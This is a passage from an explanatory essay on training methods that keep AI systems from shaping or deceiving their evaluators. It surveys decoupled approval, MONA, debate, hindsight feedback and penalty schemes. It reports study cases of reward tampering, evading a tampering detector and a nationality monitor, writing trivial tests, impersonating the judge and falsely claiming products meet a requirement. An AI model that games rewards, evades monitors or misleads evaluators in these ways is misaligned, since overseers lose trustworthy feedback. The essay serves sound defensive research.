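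### Asking about actions the system did not take

In ordinary training, the evaluator scores the action that the system has just taken. If that action also inflates her scores, it gets the benefit. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, separate the action from the score. Each step of their method works as follows:

1. The system's policy picks an action, and the system carries it out.
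2. The same policy independently picks a second action, called the query.
3. The evaluator says how much she approves of the query, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely according to this score. It does not change how likely the action from step 1 is, unless the two happen to be the same.

Suppose a system is equally likely to work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next score. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 5, so the system learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, half of all scores are 5 points too high, regardless of which action is being scored. Working therefore averages 3.5 and tampering 2.5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

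The general result has the same logic. If k is the query, δ(k) is the approval it deserves and c is the distortion caused by the action, then

average observed score for k = δ(k) + average of c

Because the policy chose the action separately from the query, the average distortion c is the same for every query and doesn't affect which query looks best. Uesato and colleagues prove that, on average, training then makes the same updates as it would with undistorted feedback, even if the evaluator doesn't notice any tampering.

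This was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor records each score, so the agent can change its score by moving a block. In the table, the three rows with standard rewards used one family of training algorithms, and all the other rows used another.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
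| Standard rewards and a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, myopic | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, myopic | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic training, which scores each action only on its own immediate approval. A myopic agent had no incentive to seek out the blocks, but it moved them if it came across them on its way to the apples. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. With the other family of algorithms, tampering fell from 26% to 12%.

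Penalising a behaviour may teach an agent to evade the penalty rather than stop the behaviour, as happened with the detector. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In these experiments, the approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, so the evaluator was close to ideal. Training took about 100 million steps, far more steps than people could judge. People may also find it harder to judge an action whose results they never see.

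Decoupling's main weakness against early shaping is that it assumes the distortion is the same for every query. If a charming opening made the accountant add a point to every rating, the effect would cancel out. But in the original payroll example, the polished opening raised the expected rating of a flawed program and not that of a correct one. This distortion depends on what she is judging, so decoupling can't remove it.

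When the proposed action is a message, the query can also influence the accountant. She has to read the message to judge it, so it can persuade her even if the assistant never sends it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which an action raises the feedback for that same action. They suspect their method can still work if such actions are rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

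### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) rely on myopia more directly in *MONA*. They distinguish reward hacks that need only one step from multi-step hacks, which need at least two, such as winning the accountant's trust at turn one and handing over an untested program at turn five. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), aims to remove the incentive for multi-step hacks even when the evaluator can't recognise them.

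Ordinary training chooses each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA instead chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is the overseer's own estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still act with the future in mind, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer. In the causal influence diagram, the action has no path to later rewards, so the system has no incentive to influence the evaluator's state at turn five. It does have an incentive to influence the approval it gets now.

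Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs could easily pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs were better.

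This setting is the closest to early shaping because the first step changes how the second is judged. But the evaluator that changes is a list of tests, which has no beliefs. The researchers also told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary use.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. With MONA, changing the nationality did not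 affect the decision, and the model did about as well as possible without that information.

The third setting was a grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then get rewarded for pushing both in. The fully myopic agent didn't do this, but agents trained to look further ahead did.

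### What counts as approval

MONA can lose its benefit if the approval depends on actual outcomes. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval of each rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The model learned to hide the nationality again, because the tone of its rewrites influenced the copy. The model was still myopic, but the approval now carried information back from the later step.

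They describe a range of ways to construct approval. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task herself, which limits the system to plans she could carry out. They expect it will often be better for her to predict how useful the action will be if the system continues the task, without seeing what it does next. She could also ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might foresee a successful hack and bid up the price without disclosing it. If she waits and scores the real outcome, the method becomes ordinary training.

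Because of this restriction, a system trained with MONA won't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. In January 2025, before most of the cheating results described in the previous section, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

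*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a small follow-up, suggests that the quality of the approval may be the practical obstacle. Heath used the original researchers' published data from the camera setting to confirm that an ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and a MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from a model trained to predict good and bad behaviour. The best agent trained with this approval never hacked the reward either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

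Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems plausible, since these runs had at most 3,072 steps and the original ones had about a million. An agent that rarely manages the task also has little chance to show that it would hack the reward, so the result doesn't show whether learned approval is safe once the agent becomes competent.

### Three remedies in the three-turn example

In the three-turn example, the assistant could spend its one unit of effort on polish at turn one or real work at turn three, and a reward that tracked the evaluator's impression favoured polish by almost three to one. Suppose the designer instead judges every turn as she would have in her starting state, and adds up the three scores. Real work then scores 0.4 and polish 0.3. Real work also scored higher under the plain average of apparent quality. Judging from a fixed state removes the extra reward for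 making a good impression early, but still rewards the assistant for looking good.

Myopic training has a different problem. At turn one, the assistant gets 0.3 for polish and nothing for saving effort for real work, because the benefit of that work comes only at turn three. It therefore spends all its effort polishing its opening. This is the same choice as before, and it leaves her with the same inflated impression, even though training never rewarded the assistant for affecting her final impression.

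Far-sighted approval can correct this. If the overseer understands that testing at turn three will be worth 0.4, she can give the assistant 0.4 at turn one for holding back, which is more than the 0.3 it would get for polish. If she underestimates the value of testing and gives only 0.2, the assistant will polish. It could also use its opening message to convince her that presentation matters more than testing, because influencing her approval within the turn still increases its reward.

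A path-specific objective would score turn three as if turn one had left her impression unchanged. Polish would then earn nothing, and real work would earn the same 0.04 as before. But real work at turn one, which earned 0.151 when the reward tracked her impression, would also earn nothing. The designer would need a separate reward for the quality of the opening, and if that reward depended on how the opening looked, polish would be rewarded again.

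### Penalties on predicted changes

All the methods so far try to make the system indifferent to the evaluator's later state. A designer can also penalise changes to it, and this requires a model of how it changes. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) develops this approach for systems that recommend content. It has three parts:

1. Learn from users' behaviour how recommendations change their preferences.
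2. Before releasing a new recommender, predict how it would change them.
3. Compare the prediction with changes that the designer considers safe, and penalise the recommender during training for departing from them.

The baseline for comparison can be a user's initial preferences or the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. In tests on simulated users, penalised recommenders kept preferences significantly closer to these safe baselines than unpenalised ones did, whether training optimised for one step ahead or many.

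The safeguard here is a model of how people change, which suggests that building such a model is not inherently a mistake.

A good enough model is hard to get. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices, using assumptions about how people choose. Its designers can test its predictions of behaviour, but not its inferences about the underlying preferences. Recommender companies at least have long records of what people saw and what they did next, but few such records exist for how an accountant's trust responds to an AI assistant's explanations. Developers might have to send manipulative messages to people like her to learn how such messages would affect her.

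A model trained only on harmless conversations avoids this problem but is likely to be least accurate for the messages that matter most. Training the system against the model's predictions could then lead it to use whatever kinds of influence the model underestimates, just as the apple-collecting agent found an undetected way to move the blocks. Penalizing every change in belief would also discourage an assistant from correcting the accountant's mistakes.

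### Which version of the person should decide

A penalty needs a baseline, and choosing one means deciding which changes in a person are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues examine this choice with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). An ordinary Markov decision process has the possible states of the world, the available actions, the chance of reaching each next state, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person's possible cognitive states and gives each its own reward function.

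The same event can therefore have several values. In the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they occur will convert him if its horizon is long enough. No policy is best by the standards Bob holds both before and after his conversion, because he would at first want the system never to show him the theories and later want it always to show them.

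Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can be in one of two states and can't return from the second to the first. A system that adds up reactions as they occur will move a person to the second state if its horizon is long enough and the average long-run reward is higher there than it could be in the first.

A short horizon isn't always safer, though. Clickbait pleases a user immediately but lowers her opinion of the service later. A system that optimizes only for her next response will show her clickbait that a system with a longer horizon would learn to avoid.

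Judging everything by the person's initial preferences can lock those preferences in, even though it seems to remove the incentive to change them. If Bob has already been converted when the system starts, the best policy is to keep showing him the theories, and to convert him again if he ever recovers. This objective can also push people away from their initial preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to become a poet, but would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him one, although this leaves him worse off by 10 per step by his new standards.

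The researchers compare eight objectives, and every one has a serious flaw.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob over a long enough horizon |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even with a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in initial preferences and can still make Derek a poet |
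| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Ignores improvements the AI could bring, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Someone must choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
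| ParetoUD | Every version, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

These objectives fail because, when versions of a person disagree, following one version can harm the person by another's standards. The last objective avoids this by giving every version a veto. Among the policies that no version vetoes, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. But in Bob's case every showing harms one version, so the system has to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no action passes this test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

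Ordinary RLHF is most like the final-reward objective, because evaluators usually judge an output after reading all of it. The accountant's rating at turn five works the same way. If a system can change her standards before she applies them, it gains from doing so, however short the job is.

The comparison shows that each objective can fail, but not how often. The examples are tiny, and the researchers assume that the designer knows exactly how people change and what would happen if the AI did nothing. Real designers know neither, so their task is harder.

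The accountant's case is easier than Bob's in one respect. Bob's two versions want different things, and no fact can show which is right, whereas the trusting accountant and the suspicious one both want correct payslips and disagree about whether the program produces them. The designer therefore has a good reason to privilege the judgement the accountant would make if she knew the facts, which a belief-correcting reward tries to estimate. This works only if someone checks whether the payslips are correct without relying on the assistant's account.

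## Collecting and checking judgements so that shaping shows

An accountant who has spent an hour with the payroll assistant can't easily tell whether it has influenced her. Developers can change who judges the work, when they judge it and what they know at the time, without changing the training objective. Some of these changes reduce the reward for early shaping, while others only make it visible. Most of the evidence comes from studies of persuasion or reward hacking in general, so we often have to infer how well a safeguard would work against early shaping.

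### Evaluators who did not see the conversation

The polished opening raises the accountant's rating because its effect lasts from b_2 to b_5. A colleague who receives only the finished program and a task description has no earlier impressions of the assistant. If the training signal comes from the colleague's rating, the assistant gets no reward for charming the accountant.

A fresh evaluator is protected from influence in the conversation, but not in the work itself. A program can contain confident comments and a reassuring summary, which the evaluator will also read. The people who checked programs for Wen and colleagues had no history with the model either, yet they approved more faulty programs after the model was trained.

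A fresh evaluator can also be wrong because she knows too little. If the accountant agreed at turn two to drop a feature, her colleague may mark the program down for lacking it. The colleague therefore needs a statement of what the accountant wanted. The accountant should write this statement herself, preferably before the first turn, because the assistant could influence the colleague by writing it.

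### The order of the evidence

When pieces of evidence don't depend on one another, as with a set of test results, a developer can show them to the evaluator in random order so that the assistant doesn't control what the evaluator sees first. If the turns in the three-turn example were independent items, random order would give them equal weight on average, and real work would earn more than polish.

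*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that speaking order affects how people judge AI arguments. Its 369 participants read written debates about detective stories, in which one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when that accuser spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order throughout. The two figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

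*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured the second speaker instead. This disagreement is a good reason to randomise the order, because developers can do so without knowing which position has the advantage. But randomising only balances the advantage across many ratings, and each rating is still biased. It is also of little use for the conversation itself, because the turns have to be read in order.

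### Telling evaluators when they were wrong

Telling evaluators promptly whether their judgements were correct gives the update rule better evidence. An evaluator who learns that she approved a faulty program can lower her trust before the next job. However, Jones and colleagues found that a confirmed good record can also make a later falsehood more persuasive.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, combined feedback with a reward for accurate beliefs. Their judges questioned experts about a story they couldn't read themselves. After each round, a judge stated the probability of each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

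log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

A judge who assigns 80% probability to the correct answer scores −0.32, and one who assigns it 50% scores −1. Each additional round deducts 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to improve their score by more than that. Judges score best on average by stating what they believe, so being pleased with an expert doesn't raise their score. They also learned the correct answer after each session.

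The researchers used feedback to help judges improve but didn't measure its effect separately. They note that feedback may not be available when people use debate in practice. A developer could verify a random sample of jobs and tell the evaluators the results, provided the assistant can't predict which jobs will be checked.

### Ratings given after the consequences

The accountant's rating at turn five is partly a forecast, since no one has yet been paid using the program. If she waits until after payday to rate it, she no longer has to guess whether the payslips are right, so a misleading opening has less influence on her rating.

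*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences can be slow or harmful, so a language model simulates them. A simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, the simulation produces an outcome, and the evaluator gives feedback only after that. The simulated outcome must not depend on what the chatbot said about it. Keeping the conversation out of the simulating model's input is one way to ensure this. The simulation may still be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve its score by making the evaluator's forecast more optimistic.

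A test of the method used a shopping chatbot that could see the specifications of three products. The user had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about it. A simulated user compared pairs of interactions, either immediately or in hindsight, after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two of them did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly reported that none did.

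The researchers then had 200 people each use one of the two chatbots. True utility was −1 if a person bought something unsuitable and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
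| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one left its users worse off than if they had bought nothing. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, these ratings had no significant correlation with true utility.

Hindsight ratings can reflect only consequences that appear before the rating is given. Payroll work with an error that shows up at the end of the tax year would still earn full marks in the first month. In the human study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information, so their second ratings couldn't have exposed a chatbot that had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. The evaluator also remembers the conversation, and goodwill from a charming opening may still raise her rating once she knows the outcome.

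Hindsight feedback is in tension with myopic training because it deliberately gives credit for later results, which myopic training blocks. If an assistant can affect what the accountant learns about payday, for instance by filtering complaints from staff, hindsight feedback rewards it for doing so. Hindsight feedback is therefore safest when this information reaches her through a channel the assistant doesn't control.

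### A second adviser who disagrees

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge sees both systems' arguments, so neither system controls the evidence alone. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for the right answer half the time.

Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between human experts and 74% after talking to one such expert. With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, the two formats did equally well. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), accuracy varied less among the 21 human judges in debates than with a single adviser, mainly because judges differed greatly in how well they resisted a wrong adviser.

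Two later studies measured what people believed before and after.

| Study and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one. The adviser changed the judge's mind in about half of them. Debate had a clear advantage among judges with mainstream views, but its 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues used lesser-known scientific and technological developments.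 Their debate group began ten points lower than the single-adviser group and so had more room to improve, which makes the contrast in the table look larger than it probably is.

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single adviser. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the single-adviser result. Among mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer, confidence rose by 20 points with a single adviser and 10 points with debate.

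To see whether the first round settles the verdict, researchers need judgements from every round. Michael and colleagues collected these, but Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues recorded beliefs only before and after the arguments. Early impressions may matter even in debate, since in a third of the mistakes that Michael and colleagues analysed, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind. Requiring one more round after any change of mind would be an easy precaution.

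Manipulation still works when an opponent can reply. In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's later turns to add length, jargon or flawed logic, or to exploit anchoring. Together, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was right. The estimate for anchoring alone was 9.2 points, but its uncertainty interval included zero. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulated side. They chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants.

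Debate helps AI judges less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised the accuracy of one older model, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

In their panels of human judges, weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, and discussion after the debate added nothing. Panels of copies of one AI model did worse when they had to reach a consensus, because judges in the minority gave way whether or not they were right. Among AI panels, discussion helped only when they combined different models. Fresh evaluators should probably record their ratings before they talk to one another, and certainly before they talk to the accountant.

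### Training against a critic

Those studies tested debate on models that were already trained, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it during training. A Google model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the Google model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

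Because the problems had known answers, the researchers could track the reward, the accuracy of the solutions and how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth throughout training. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge became less reliable. The model learned to write comments in its solutions that impersonated the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

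With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The debate version used a learning rate four times lower and trained the problem solver on only half of each batch, so slower learning may explain part of the delay in hacking, though it wouldn't easily explain the higher peak accuracy.

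The critic also needed a word limit. Without one, it wrote long critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Allowing the solver to reply then kept the judge reliable for longer. Having the judge compare two solutions side by side, another common safeguard, backfired because the model learned to exploit the judge faster than in the baseline.

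Mathematics has definite answers, and an opponent may find flattery or an unjustified tone of confidence much harder to expose than a mathematical error. The experiment also tested single solutions, so there were no opening turns whose influence could build up. A critic for the payroll assistant would need to see the whole conversation and be able to tell the accountant that the opening gave her no evidence about the program.

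### Varied simulators and evolving penalties

If the evaluator is a simulated user, a system can learn that simulator's habits. This happened in *LOGIGEN* when the simulator's replies were too predictable, and the researchers' tests show that a developer could easily miss it. They trained some agents with predictable replies and others with varied replies, then tested both groups on the familiar simulator and on one based on a different model.

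The agent trained with predictable replies kept its high scores with the familiar simulator. With the unfamiliar one, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 of 1,000 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with varied replies had no such drop and eventually overtook it. A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have chosen the worse agent.

Because the reward came from checking a database, not from the simulator's opinion, the agent had not learned to win better ratings for the same work. The researchers suspect it had learned phrasings that drew extra hints or helpful replies from the simulator. Randomising the simulator's wording makes such habits less dependable, but it doesn't change which phrasings the simulator responds to. If every simulated accountant trusts confident openings, varying the accountants' vocabulary won't help. Developers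 would also need simulators built on different models, with different standards and levels of trust, and should audit the mix for simulated users who reward bad behaviour.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, leave the evaluator alone and adjust the score before it reaches the system. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It describes each habit as a rule, and a second model checks every new response against the current rules. The training reward is then

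reward model's score − 0.5 × number of rules broken

They tested this on counselling and creative writing, using outside benchmarks to measure quality. With the reward model alone, its score kept rising while the counselling benchmark score fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.39. About 60% of counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, the counselling benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84.

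Two other remedies also failed. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to four replies, scoring each reply in the context of the conversation so far. The reward model now had the context to detect the counsellor's repetition, but the scores it gave still rose as quality fell. Every reply shared credit for the conversation's average score, so this training could also have rewarded an opening that improved later scores, though the researchers didn't test for that. They also retrained the reward model with about 15,000 comparisons that marked the known habits as worse. The system then exploited the reward model mostly through different habits.

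Penalties work only on habits that someone can already see in the responses. The model that proposes rules must also find the habit in answers to at least two different prompts. An opening line repeated across many jobs would be easy to catch, but an assistant that wins each accountant's trust in a different way might leave no common phrase to penalise. Checking each reply separately could also miss a plan spread over several turns.

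### A swap test for early shaping

To detect early shaping directly, a developer can change the opening of a conversation and keep the work the same. Liu and colleagues' experiment is a partial template. They left the opening turns and the other side's arguments untouched and rewrote one side's later turns. A swap test does the reverse:

1. At several points in training, save complete sessions together with the finished work and the original evaluator's rating.
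2. Make a second version of each session with a plain opening. Keep the later turns, but remove any references to the original opening from both versions.
3. Assign new readers at random to one version. Let them test the work if they want to, then ask for a rating.
4. Ask fresh evaluators to rate the work without the conversation.
5. Have someone verify the quality of the work on the same scale, using checks the assistant can't influence.

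The table gives invented results for the payroll assistant, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Point in training | Original evaluator | Readers, original opening | Readers, plain opening | Fresh evaluators | Verified quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| Middle | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Late | 8.5 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

The gap between the original rating and verified quality grows from 0.4 to 2.5 points. Subtracting each column from the one before it attributes 1.4 points of the late gap to the opening, 0.3 to taking part in the session and 0.1 to the rest of the conversation. Switching to fresh evaluators would remove these parts, but the remaining 0.7 points are there even for them, so the work itself has become more misleading. Verified quality also peaks in the middle of training, and a developer who watched only the ratings would have continued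 past that point.

If ratings typically vary by about 2 points between readers, the test needs roughly 32 readers per version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-point effect, and about 250 per version for a half-point effect. The reward model is much easier to test, since it can score thousands of sessions with swapped openings. If it raises scores more for the polished opening than people do, training is rewarding early shaping more strongly than the evaluators would.

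Developers could measure what modelling the evaluator adds by running this test on assistants trained with and without a reward that tracks b_t, and comparing how fast the opening effect grows in each group.

A swap would miss some early influence. If the assistant uses turn one to find out which reports the accountant checks, the benefit to the assistant shows up in the work, which the test holds fixed. Fresh evaluators who check different reports would be more likely to notice this. Replayed conversations also can't show how an opening changed the questions that the accountant asked during the session. To see that, the developer has to run new sessions with different openings, and then the work will differ too.

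### Early influence that helps the evaluator

A good opening should sometimes change a rating. Suppose the overtime rules changed in July, and the assistant explains in its first turn why the new payslips look odd. Readers who miss the explanation will mark a correct program down. A simple swap test would show that the opening has a large effect on ratings, which could lead a developer to train the assistant to stop explaining things.

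The same problem arises when an assistant corrects a mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' study, single advisers who were right persuaded 75% of the judges who had begun with the wrong answer, while those who were wrong persuaded 51% of the judges who had begun with the right one. A test that counted changed minds would treat both as influence and flag the correct advisers more often.

A better test is whether the opening helps people tell good work from bad. The developer can make a second copy of the finished program, put a known flaw in it and try each opening with both copies. These ratings are also invented.

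| Opening | Correct program | Flawed program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Explains the overtime rule | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Polished | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 |

If readers rate only the correct program, the explanation looks more suspicious than the polish, because it raises the rating by 2 points and the polish raises it by only 1.5. When they also rate the flawed program, the polish looks more suspicious, because it hides the flaw that the explanation helps them notice.

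The answer depends on which flaw the developer plants. An accurate account of the overtime rules might draw attention away from an error in pension contributions, so the developer should try several flaws, including some that the opening doesn't mention.

An opening can also change what counts as correct, so the test needs a fixed standard. If the assistant has talked the accountant out of wanting departmental totals, whether a program without them is complete depends on whether her new view should count. The developer can judge the program against the requirements the accountant wrote before the first turn, and ask her to confirm any later change with someone other than the assistant.
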